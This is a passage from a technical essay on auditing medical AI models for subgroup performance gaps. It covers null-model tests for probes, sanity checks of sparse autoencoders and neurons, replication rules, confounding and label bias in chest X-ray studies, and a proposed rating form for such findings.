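With B null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 null models and 0.0099 for 100. A Bonferroni correction for 100 groups would require at least 1,999 null models. An alternative is to compare the real model's best score across all the groups with each null model's best, as in the permutation test on the largest gap. Twenty null models are then enough to reach the 0.05 threshold.

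The researchers applied the test to probes on 1,000 film-review sentences, using 100 random versions of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random versions.

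#### Choosing the null model

The choice of null model determines what a comparison can show. In a third experiment, the researchers probed Pythia for the latitude and longitude of named places. This time they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers, which let them separate the contributions of the two. A fully random model would not have allowed this. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they had learned something about location beyond what the embeddings contained.

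Other options include shuffling the labels, which tests whether the method finds patterns where none exist, and using a partly trained version of the model. Randomly rotating the activations hardly affects a linear probe but mixes up individual neurons, so it is suited to testing claims about single neurons.

A probe could probably detect race even in a model with random weights if the hospital notes contain the term "African-American". An auditor who reports that a trained model has learned to represent race should therefore show that the probe does better on the trained model than on versions with random weights. If it doesn't, the trained model may still use race, because a model can use information that it merely passes along from the text. The test also doesn't show whether error rates differ between groups.

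#### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a model can go wrong. The examples from audits are added here:

- **Estimation error.** The result varies with the sample or the seed, or nobody corrected for the number of tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly. An auditor might look for one race latent when the information is spread over hundreds.
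- **Non-identifiability.** Incompatible explanations fit equally well, for example when either of two latents is enough to produce a high-risk rating.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** An auditor reports that a model uses race after showing only that a probe can read it.

The random BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. Standard statistics can handle estimation error, and null models can handle much of the mismatch. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper presents as the deeper problem. When the evidence doesn't distinguish between two latents, the paper's advice would be to report both as possible explanations. More varied interventions may separate them later.

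The paper exempts exploratory work because such work is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. An auditor can therefore look through latents for hypotheses without first running 100 random models.

Retraining the autoencoder can, on its own, expose a random model that the latents' descriptions can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2, few latents were stable across training runs, but their descriptions could still score well.

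### Autoencoders with random parts

An auditor can also randomise the tool instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions that could learn only in part. One version kept the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder directions. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions move, provided that each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

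| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: how well a latent's description predicts when it activates | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing: how well one latent identifies a concept, such as a profession | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing: how cleanly changing latents alters one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results make it hard to treat a good score as proof that a latent corresponds to something the model itself uses. The probing result matters most for audits. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some latents will match a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands of them. A race latent that an auditor selects as the best of 16,000 could also be a chance match, and the auditor could check by running the same search on an autoencoder with random parts.

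But some of these "random" versions were less restricted than the name suggests. The editing score of 0.73 must come from the soft-frozen version, since the fully frozen ones reached only about 0.57 to 0.63. The soft-frozen version could learn a good deal, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, the main model they used, typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

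Freezing the decoder completely is a stricter test. At one setting, the autoencoder with a frozen decoder scored 0.70 on probing, matching the trained autoencoder, but its encoder could still learn when each latent should activate. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

A test on artificial data suggests that autoencoders may miss features of small groups. The researchers created 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four types of autoencoder to find them. All four rebuilt the data reasonably well, explaining 71% of its variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, and the features they found were almost exclusively the most common ones. The lack of a latent for a rare group of patients is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent that group.

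Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. Their results also don't rule out using latents to find leads, since even a partly random latent can pick out patients for whom the model performs badly.

### More stable autoencoders

One response is to penalise large weights when training autoencoders. When Jedryszek and Crook did this, the share of surviving latents common to three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%, and the success rate of steering attempts rose from 6.3% to 13.0%.

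With the penalty, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained in the model used for steering. A smaller total makes a high percentage easier to reach, but it doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the number of latents also rose, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). The gain in steering is less certain. The researchers sampled 300 latents from each autoencoder but excluded 115 from the penalised one because they had no valid description. Counting these as failures would lower its success rate from 13.0% to 8.0%.

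The greater concern for an audit is that the 90% of latents the penalty removes may include those for rare groups. The tool would then be more reproducible but unable to find the groups the auditor is looking for.

Another approach is to keep only stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Selecting latents this way could discard rare ones, so an auditor might use the full pool for exploration and the stable set for claims about the model's internals.

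### Reading neurons directly

Neurons are part of the model, so reading them doesn't require training an autoencoder or choosing a random seed for one. Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that this problem is much smaller than most of the field believes.

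Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates from preliminary audits of one language model, Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations a researcher includes.

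Two other papers support parts of Cammarata's argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder latents. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. They concede that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

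The sparsity result may not hold as strongly in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. These figures concern how many neurons an auditor would need to read, and don't show that the neurons are hard to understand.

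In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

That finding is easy to misapply in a subgroup audit. One neuron in the study promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has a single meaning even though the texts that activate it have little in common. An auditor who groups patients by whether their notes activate a neuron is relying on the neuron's inputs, which could be just as mixed.

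Using neurons therefore avoids dependence on the tool's random seed, but most of the other problems remain. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so multiplicity is an even bigger problem than with 16,000 latents. The neurons' descriptions can still be wrong, and retraining the model would produce a new set of neurons.

In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped auditors find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. An auditor should probably train a classifier when labels for a patient group are available, and use neurons when they are not.

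### A replication protocol

Before running any repeats, the auditor should write down which ones the claim needs and what will count as success. One workable protocol is this:

1. **Retrain the tool**, if the claim refers to a latent or cluster. Use at least five seeds and a second type of tool. Success means that the closest match flags mostly the same patients, by a minimum overlap fixed in advance, and that the gap has the same direction each time.
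2. **Run null models**, if the claim is that the model has learned something about the group. Success means a p-value below 0.05 after accounting for every latent or group searched.
3. **Test fresh patients** from the hospital where the gap appeared, using the frozen group definition and outcome.
4. **Test each other hospital** that uses the model, and report its gap separately.
5. **Test retrained and newer models** only if the claim extends to them.

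The gaps from different seeds come from the same patients, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the gap exists. The auditor should report the range of the gaps and not average them as though each came from a new study.

For fresh patients, other hospitals and other models, a successful repeat has a gap in the same direction and of a compatible size. The sizes are compatible if

|gap in repeat − original gap| ≤ 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

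where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two gaps. The original gap should come from the first confirmatory test, because the gap in the search data is usually too large.

This rule is stricter than checking whether two confidence intervals overlap. In the chelation trials, the interval for the hazard ratio in diabetic patients ran from 0.44 to 0.79 in TACT and from 0.76 to 1.16 in TACT2. The intervals overlap slightly and both estimates favour treatment, so TACT2 would count as a successful replication under a looser rule. But a test of the difference between the two results gives a p-value of about 0.01, so TACT2 correctly counts as a failed replication under the stricter rule.

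A repeat doesn't have to be statistically significant by itself. If a gap is real and each of three repeats has an 80% chance of detecting it, all three will be significant only 51% of the time. Suppose the original gap was 5 percentage points and the gap in a repeat is 3 points, each with a standard error of 2. The repeat has a p-value of 0.13, but its gap is in the same direction as the original and consistent with it in size. Averaging the two gives a gap of 4 points with a standard error of 1.4 and a p-value of about 0.005.

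Dropping the requirement for significance lets weak evidence pass in two ways. A tiny study's result is compatible with almost any gap, so each repeat should be large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the smallest gap that matters. Direction alone is also weak evidence, since three repeats will all match the original direction one time in eight even if there is no gap. The average across all the independent tests should therefore meet the standard in the frozen statement, whether that is a gap above zero or above a stated minimum. More precise results should count for more in that average.

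A failed repeat narrows the claim according to what the auditor changed. If the latent disappears with a new seed but the gap recurs in new patients who fit the written description, the auditor should drop the claim about the latent and keep the claim about the patients. If the gap disappears in new patients from the same hospital, the claim about the patients fails even if the latent recurs across seeds.

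## Whether a confirmed gap is a bias of the model

A gap that recurs in new patients is not due to chance, but the model may not be its cause. Ablation can show that part of a gap depends on the model's representation of a group. The rest may come from the patients, the equipment or the records.

The angle of the images alone can produce a sizable gap between groups. In the chest X-ray study, Bissoto and colleagues found that the model's sensitivity was 12 percentage points higher on images taken from back to front. If 70% of the sick patients in one group and 30% in another had such images, sensitivity would differ between the groups by about 5 percentage points. Pacemakers could have a similar effect.

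### Why the best possible model can show a gap

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris et al., 2025) argues that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect real disparities. Groups that live in worse conditions tend to have more illness, and even a perfectly fitted model's error rates depend on the mix of patients.

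In an invented example, a model predicts deaths in hospital for low-risk patients, 5% of whom die, and high-risk patients, 40% of whom die. The model always recognises which group a patient belongs to, and it flags every high-risk patient.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients, none flagged | 800, of whom 40 die | 400, of whom 20 die |
| High-risk patients, all flagged | 200, of whom 80 die | 600, of whom 240 die |
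| Sensitivity | 80 of 120 deaths, 67% | 240 of 260 deaths, 92% |
| False alarm rate | 120 of 880 survivors, 14% | 360 of 740 survivors, 49% |

The model misses a third of the deaths in group A and only 8% in group B. Its risk estimates are exact for every patient, and it treats patients with equal risk the same way, so the gap comes entirely from the different mix of risks in the two groups. Unless it flagged everybody or nobody, the hospital could equalise the two rates only by treating patients with the same risk differently according to their group.

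### Causal diagrams in words

To work out when such gaps will appear, Pfohl and colleagues draw diagrams connecting the model's inputs, the outcome and the group. When a model predicts death from age and blood pressure, the arrow runs from the inputs to the outcome. When the input is an X-ray, the arrow runs from the outcome to the input, because disease changes the image. In these diagrams, the group causes neither the inputs nor the outcome. A two-headed arrow links it to one or both, and represents unmeasured factors, such as poverty, that differ between groups and affect health.

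| Diagram | How the groups differ | What accounts for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of patients differs, but the same features mean the same risk | The features |
| Outcome shift | The mix is the same, but the same features mean different risks | Neither features nor outcome alone |
| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | The outcome |
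| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common but looks different | Neither features nor outcome alone |

A variable "accounts for" a gap if the gap disappears among people with the same value of that variable. The hospital example is a covariate shift. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) explains that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed in chest X-rays, which may cause a presentation shift. Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once.

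The label shift row applies to models that do not take the group as an input. If two groups differ only in prevalence, such a model will have the same sensitivity and specificity in both. So a difference in prevalence alone can't explain a gap in sensitivity. Something else must differ, such as how severe the disease is or whether the image reveals the patient's group.

### Comparing similar patients

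Medicine has a version of this check. One of the criteria Sun and colleagues added to the older list is whether a subgroup effect is independent of other subgroup effects. If a drug seems to work better in women, and the women in the trial were younger than the men, investigators should test whether the difference between the sexes persists after adjusting for age.

**Stratifying** is the simplest way to do this in an audit. The auditor divides patients into strata such as age bands, measures the gap within each, and averages the results. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare insurance groups in 117 chest X-ray models. Patients aged 60 or over supplied 81% of the images for Medicare, but only 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. False alarm rates differed significantly between insurance groups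 in 116 models when patients were compared within hospitals, but in only 18 when they were compared within age bands of each hospital.

Age seems to explain most of the insurance gap. The median difference fell only from 0.089 to 0.063, but the difference expected from chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054, so the excess over chance fell from about 0.07 to about 0.01. The drop from 116 to 18 doesn't by itself show that age was responsible, because smaller strata make any gap harder to detect.

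Stratifying assumes that the groups don't differ in any other relevant way within a stratum, and that each stratum has enough people from every group. Controlling for more variables makes the first assumption more plausible but leaves fewer people in each stratum. When Lotfinia and colleagues held only the hospital fixed, a race difference in AUROC typically had to exceed 0.066 to be significant, before correction for multiple tests. When they also held the image view and age band fixed, it had to exceed 0.143.

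**Reweighting** can handle more characteristics at once. The version that Pfohl and colleagues propose works like this:

1. Choose the characteristics to hold equal, such as risk level.
2. For each patient in the whole population, estimate the probability of belonging to group A given those characteristics.
3. Weight each patient by that probability and calculate the model's performance.
4. Subtract the result from the model's performance in group A.

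In the hospital example, group A contains 800 of the 1,200 low-risk patients and 200 of the 800 high-risk patients, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/4. The 60 missed deaths then count as 40 and the 320 flagged deaths as 80. The weighted sensitivity is 80 out of 120, or 67%, the same as group A's, so none of the gap is left to attribute to the model.

This method assumes that the chosen characteristics include everything that matters, that the estimated probabilities are accurate, and that the groups overlap on those characteristics. If the characteristics predict group membership almost perfectly, the weights select group A itself, and the gap vanishes whatever its cause. Reweighting on a full image embedding carries this risk because a probe can predict sex or race from it. Recorded characteristics such as age and view are safer.

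**Conditional-independence tests** check whether group membership adds information once the auditor knows something else, such as the model's score. If 30% of patients who score 0.3 die in one group and 45% in the other, the same score corresponds to a different risk in each group, and the model underestimates risk in the second. Pfohl and colleagues also ran such tests on Californian census data, holding a person's other features equal. Race and ethnicity added more information about who had public health insurance than about who earned over $50,000.

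These tests assume that the labels are correct and that the data represent the people the model will serve. Even then, a bad model can pass. For example, a model that gives everyone the same score, and so doesn't distinguish high-risk people from low-risk people, passes the score test if both groups have the same average risk.

Adjusting for features has a related weakness. Suppose a model performs poorly on older patients' X-rays because its training data included few of them. It will also perform poorly on any group with many older members, and the gap will disappear when the auditor compares people of the same age. The auditor would then attribute the gap to case mix, even though a better model would have reduced it.

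### When the data leave people out

Selection bias can make both group comparisons and conditional-independence tests unreliable. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, the dataset included 80% of the people without the outcome from each of two groups. It included 50% of the people with the outcome from one group, but only 25% from the other.

Consider people whose true risk is 50%. In the selected data, the outcome appears in 38% of them in one group and 24% in the other. A model that fits these data perfectly will score them 0.38 and 0.24. It will pass a test of whether scores match recorded outcomes, because the people missing from the data are also missing from the test. Finding the error requires outside knowledge of how people entered the data.

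Selection is less of a problem when it depends only on the features or the group, because a model that predicts accurately for each group in the data will then also do so outside it. But selection can still change the case mix and therefore the size of the gap.

Chest X-ray audits have a selection problem of this kind. In MIMIC-CXR, a widely used dataset from a Boston hospital, race and insurance records exist only for patients who entered intensive care, which leaves out about 100,000 images. Race comparisons on these data therefore describe unusually sick patients.

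### The dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

That detail about MIMIC-CXR comes from the study that started the best-known argument over these questions. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public datasets, separately and combined, totaling 707,626 images. They measured how often a model gave the label "no finding" to patients whose records listed a disease. In MIMIC-CXR, this underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women.

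The same groups generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, since random errors would raise the rates of both missed cases and false alarms. The pattern does count against random error, but case mix can also produce it, as it does for group A in the hospital example.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the study could not separate a biased model from biased data. They pointed to differences in age, disease prevalence and labelling. In CheXpert, another of the datasets, 7 to 9% of images of women over 40 were labelled "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14 to 21% for women under 40. A model that can infer a patient's age from the image may therefore predict "no finding" more often for young women. In *Confounding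 factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also objected on grounds of confounding.

The labelling argument is more troubling, because the test labels came from the same source as the training labels. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each contain 200 sick people, but doctors recorded all 200 in one group and only 150 in the other. A perfect model would seem to raise 50 false alarms in the second group, while a model that copied the doctors' mistakes would show no gap.

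This argument shows that the test was unreliable, but it doesn't explain the result. The perfect model in the example seems to *over*diagnose the neglected group, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the reverse. Their result could come from a model that had learned from biased labels to score a group too low, or from differences in age or disease.

#### Later evidence

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested the case-mix explanation by resampling the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR test sets to balance race, age and disease prevalence. The gaps in true and false positive rates shrank but did not disappear.

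Evidence on whether label errors cause the gap is more mixed. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed about labels at similar rates across groups, and concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause. But similar disagreement rates do not rule out biased labels, because radiologists who all overlook disease in the same group will agree with one another.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested the effect of such errors by mislabelling 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy before training. Performance did not fall significantly when the groups were hard to tell apart in the images (AUROC below 0.9). As the groups became easier to tell apart, the model did worse on the mislabelled group. Biased labels therefore seem to harm a group mainly when the model can recognise its members.

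Lotfinia and colleagues provide the broadest evidence so far. They asked whether models rank patients less accurately in some race groups (a difference in AUROC), or whether the models' performance differs between groups only at the threshold for calling an image positive.

| Race differences across 117 models | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
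| Models with a significant difference in sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant difference in false alarm rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference in false alarms per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |

In the pooled data from all the hospitals, 40 models did show a significant race difference in AUROC. The race groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, so some of that difference probably reflected differences between hospitals.

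In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the fewest false alarms often also had the lowest sensitivity. Among patients under 40, the typical model detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients, with false alarm rates of 13% and 28%, respectively. A shared threshold produces this pattern when one group's scores are lower overall.

The false alarm gap was about as large with random weights in the image encoder (median 0.093) as with the public encoders (0.092). That weakens the claim in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that encoding demographic attributes leads to such gaps, at least if the encoding has to be learned. But even a random network passes on some information about race, which the classifier on top could use. Kim and colleagues also found little sign of a link between how much a model's predictions depended on race and the size of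 its race gap. The model with the weakest dependence had one of the largest gaps, and one that tied for the strongest had the smallest.

These results do not prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group. In MIMIC-CXR, the median AUROC difference was 0.060, and a difference typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, so the tests could have missed a moderate gap. The labels came from the same records as before, so shared labelling bias remains possible. AUROC did differ significantly by age within hospitals in 64 models.

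The 2021 finding and its critics are both partly right. Differences in error rates are common and too large to be due to chance. For race, though, most of the difference seems to come from where each group's scores fall relative to a shared threshold, and the cause of that shift is still unsettled.

### When two models disagree about a subgroup

An auditor might hope to expose bias by comparing models. Adu Bonsu built his framework to find subgroups with *predictive multiplicity*, where models with similar overall performance give different predictions for the same people. It takes the models whose overall AUROC is within 0.02 of the best model's and looks for the largest difference in their AUROC within a subgroup.

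His random forest and logistic regression differed by more than a preset minimum in nine of 158 subgroups, eight of which involved heart disease. Some of this disagreement may be simply because the logistic regression was the weaker model, with an overall AUROC of 0.753 compared with 0.802 for the random forest. Of the other three models he trained, only the gradient-boosted trees, at 0.791, were within the tolerance for overall AUROC.

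Adu Bonsu warns that disagreement between two models does not by itself establish that either is biased or causes a disparity. Agreement would not guarantee fairness either. Each model underestimated deaths in the tenth of heart patients it rated most at risk. The random forest predicted that 45% would die, and 54% did. Logistic regression predicted 25%, and 40% did.

Comparing models can still help identify the cause of a gap. If an equally good model has a much smaller gap on the same patients and labels, and the difference also appears in new data, the larger gap isn't an unavoidable result of the case mix.

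### Harm, cause and remedy

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues anticipated the objection that a hospital's model may miss disease more often in Black patients because the disease is rarer among them. They argue that those patients are still at a disadvantage. They are right about the disadvantage, since an undetected disease harms a patient whatever the cause of the error. Bernhardt and colleagues answer that with biased labels nobody can be sure which group the model is failing, but that is a reason to get better labels rather than to ignore the gap.

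The cause matters because it determines the remedy:

| Source of the gap | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | The gap disappears among similar patients | Better tests or inputs for the patients who are hard to judge, in every group |
| Equipment or image view | The gap disappears within one view or device | Standard imaging, or a threshold for each view |
| Scores shifted between groups | Similar AUROC, but sensitivity and false alarms both differ | A different threshold |
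| Biased labels | The gap changes when experts relabel cases or later tests settle the diagnosis | Corrected labels, then retraining |
| Selective data | Inclusion depends on both outcome and group | Data on the missing patients |
| The model | The gap persists among similar patients with reliable labels | Retraining, more data on the group or a different model |

Setting a new threshold is the easiest of these because it needs no retraining. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to setting one for each group because the hospital would have to know every patient's group, and small groups provide too little data to set a threshold accurately.

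A shared threshold chosen to protect the worst-off group avoids the first problem but produces more alerts. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, chose thresholds for rare findings this way in MIMIC-CXR. The share of cases missed in the worst-off race group fell from 94.5% to 88.0%, while alerts for rare findings tripled, from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 X-ray studies. The model still missed most of the rare findings in that group, so the model itself also needed to improve.

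The wrong remedy can make matters worse. In the example with 50 unrecorded sick patients, the perfect model seems to raise too many false alarms in the neglected group. If a hospital raised the group's threshold to equalise the false alarm rates, the model would start missing the same patients the doctors had missed.

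## Rating a finding and deciding what to do

An auditor who suspects a gap has to judge both how likely it is to be real and what the hospital should do in the meantime. An easy precaution may be worthwhile even if the gap probably isn't real.

### A rating form for gaps found in model internals

The form below is a proposed adaptation of ICEMAN to findings from model internals. Nobody has tested whether two auditors would give the same answers or whether highly rated gaps replicate more often.

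The first step in ICEMAN is to check whether the patient characteristic predates the treatment, and the rating can stop there if it does not. The equivalent check in a model audit is whether the audited model's predictions helped form the group. If they did, the auditor describes the group in words and rates the gap among everyone who fits the description. If no description is available, the rating stops.

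| Question | Definitely lowers (−−) | Probably lowers, or unclear (−) | Probably raises (+) | Definitely raises (++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did a frozen hypothesis predict the gap? | Afterthought, or gap opposite to the prediction | Vague prediction or no direction | Clear prediction, but no dated record | Registered prediction, tested on fresh cases |
| 2. Does other evidence support it? | It points the other way | Little, weak or unclear support | Indirect support, such as a similar gap in a related model | Same gap in independent patients |
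| 3. What is the p-value for the gap? | Above 0.05 | Above 0.01 and up to 0.05, or no test | Above 0.005 and up to 0.01 | 0.005 or less |
| 4. How many comparisons did the auditor make? | More than 10, uncorrected | 4 to 10, uncorrected, or an unknown number | 3 or fewer, but no registered plan | 3 or fewer in a registered plan, a correction for all of them, or one registered test on fresh cases |
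| 5. If the group depends on a threshold or setting, how did the auditor choose it? | Picked the one with the largest gap | Unclear | Fixed it in advance | Used the full range of values |
| 6. Does removing the suspected cause shrink the gap? | No, even with related features removed too | No such test, or steering only | Removal changes ordinary outputs more than removing irrelevant features does | Removal shrinks the gap more than removing irrelevant features does |
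| 7. Does the feature beat a null model? | No | Not tested | Yes, but without a correction for the search | Yes, after counting every feature searched |
| 8. Does the feature reappear when the tool is trained again? | No | Only one training run | A similar feature appears in another tool or model | Yes, with most of at least five seeds, and it flags mostly the same patients |

The questions about other evidence and the p-value are close to ICEMAN's. The cut-point question also covers activation thresholds, the number of clusters and settings such as DOMINO's γ. The count of comparisons includes every latent, cluster, outcome and prompt the auditor tried.

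The question about prediction changes more. Trial investigators usually write their protocol before they have results, but an auditor's data often exist already, so a registered prediction gets the best answer only if it is tested on cases that were not used in the search. ICEMAN also counts a biological rationale here. The form replaces that with a separate question about interventions, because an auditor can remove a feature and measure the effect.

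A finding confirmed by a single registered test on fresh cases gets the best rating for number of comparisons, however long the search was. This is safe only if the test also uses a strict p-value threshold. In the earlier example, where one lead in twenty was real, more than half of the findings confirmed at the 0.05 threshold were false. At a threshold of 0.005, about one in six would be false.

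The first four questions apply to every gap. The fifth applies only if the group depends on a threshold or setting, the sixth only if the auditor names a cause, and the last two only if the claim refers to a latent, cluster or other feature that a tool extracted. An auditor who claims only that a model misses more disease in older patients can therefore skip the last three. Schandelmaier and colleagues point out that ICEMAN rates an association, not a cause, and that the cause matters less when the aim is to identify patients who need different care.

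The form keeps ICEMAN's rules for combining answers, so the weakest answers limit the rating. ICEMAN also recommends that two people rate each claim independently and then agree on a version, which seems even more important for an untested form. Like ICEMAN, the form leaves the size of an effect out of the rating, so a gap of 1 percentage point can be rated highly credible and still be too small to matter.

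### Three findings rated

The race latent found by Ahsan and Wallace could support several claims. Here we rate the claim that, in ordinary use, this latent makes the model flag more Black patients than White patients as likely to become belligerent. The group is defined by recorded race, so the claim passes the preliminary check.

The pacemaker claim comes from cluster A10 in the chest X-ray study. Bissoto and colleagues used the model's predictions to form A10, so the cluster fails the check. But we can describe A10 by the pacemakers in its images, and the claim then becomes that the model performs worse on patients with pacemakers because it uses the device as a shortcut.

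| Question | Race latent and belligerence | Patients with pacemakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frozen hypothesis | − The latent's violent associations suggested a direction, but there is no registered prediction about ordinary answers | −− The idea came from looking through the images in a poorly performing cluster |
| 2. Other evidence | − Race gaps on other tasks, but in both directions | + Earlier studies found that X-ray models' performance depends on support devices |
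| 3. P-value | − No test without steering | −− No gap in the published figures, with balanced accuracy of 70% for pacemaker cases and overall |
| 4. Comparisons | − One outcome reported, with no count of others tried | − 15 clusters, with no count of the visual features considered |
| 5. Threshold or setting | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 6. Intervention | − Steering worked, but the removal tests used other tasks | − Retraining gained the equivalent of about six images, with no comparison run |
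| 7. Null model | − Not tested | Not applicable |
| 8. Retraining the tool | + Similar latents in three language models | Not applicable |
| **Rating** | **Low** | **Low** |

The race latent and the pacemaker finding have low ratings for different reasons. Nobody has measured the gap for the race latent, so most of its answers are "unclear" and none is in the worst column. For pacemakers, the available figures count against the claim. Bissoto and colleagues did find a second pacemaker cluster, with an accuracy of 0.73, when they switched to BiomedCLIP, but it came from the same X-rays and predictions, so it adds little evidence.

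Cluster A5, the group of mostly positive calls, fails the check and has no description to replace it, so the rating stops there. The statistical questions would not have exposed the problem, because A5's p-value is tiny, the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and they measured the gap on images they had not used to form the clusters. If the rating had continued, A5 could have reached moderate even with "unclear" answers for the prediction, other evidence and the choice of γ.

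One further test would do most to change each result:

- **Race latent:** Ask the unsteered model about belligerence, using new notes that differ only in the patient's stated race, once with the latent in place and once with it removed. If the auditor registers a prediction first, this single experiment covers the prediction, the p-value, the number of comparisons and the cause. The notes should preferably come from a second hospital, because Ahsan and Wallace took all of theirs from one.
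- **A5:** Form the clusters again without the model's predictions. If a similar group appears, the auditor can rate it.
- **Pacemakers:** Label pacemakers in a larger set of new X-rays and compare sensitivity with and without them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 47% to 37%, the auditor would need about 200 patients who have both a pacemaker and an enlarged heart.

### Whether to act on a doubtful gap

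ICEMAN recommends using the overall result for everyone when a claim has a low rating. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe this as deliberate scepticism. They treat an "unclear" answer as lowering credibility, and a low rating as a sign that the effect is probably absent. They are sceptical because few subgroup analyses find an apparent effect, and attempts to replicate those effects rarely succeed.

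This default makes sense because the overall result rests on far more patients, so it is usually the better estimate for the group as well. Abandoning it because of a fluke gives the group worse care, as happened when doctors withheld aspirin from women, probably thinking they were being careful.

The European Medicines Agency restricted durvalumab because of a subgroup difference that may not have been real. Ninomiya and colleagues give a hazard ratio for death of 0.53 in patients whose tumours carried PD-L1, and 1.36 in those with almost none. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0.79 to 2.34, so the drug might have been harmful or modestly helpful. The interaction p-value works out at about 0.005, which is strong for a subgroup claim, but the analysis was unplanned and the comparison unbalanced. The restriction protected patients with almost no PD-L1 from a useless or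 harmful drug if the difference was real, but otherwise denied them one that could have prolonged their lives.

A safety auditor can reply that this scepticism suits drugs better than models. Relative treatment effects tend to be similar across groups, whereas models' error rates often differ, as Lotfinia and colleagues found for false alarms across race groups. The default of treating an untested gap as absent also gives a company a reason not to test, since it can keep a claim's rating low that way while any patients harmed by the model's errors continue to be harmed.

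Bissoto and colleagues argue that a hospital can respond to a gap before anyone has explained it, by sending the affected patients' X-rays to a specialist and monitoring the group's results. They apply this to A5 because its error rate is known to be high.

The auditor's argument about error rates applies mainly to groups such as age bands and race. It is much weaker for a latent picked as the best of 16,000, because most such leads will be false. The argument about untested gaps is stronger. A low rating for lack of evidence should prompt a test and should not be reported as a finding that the model is fair.

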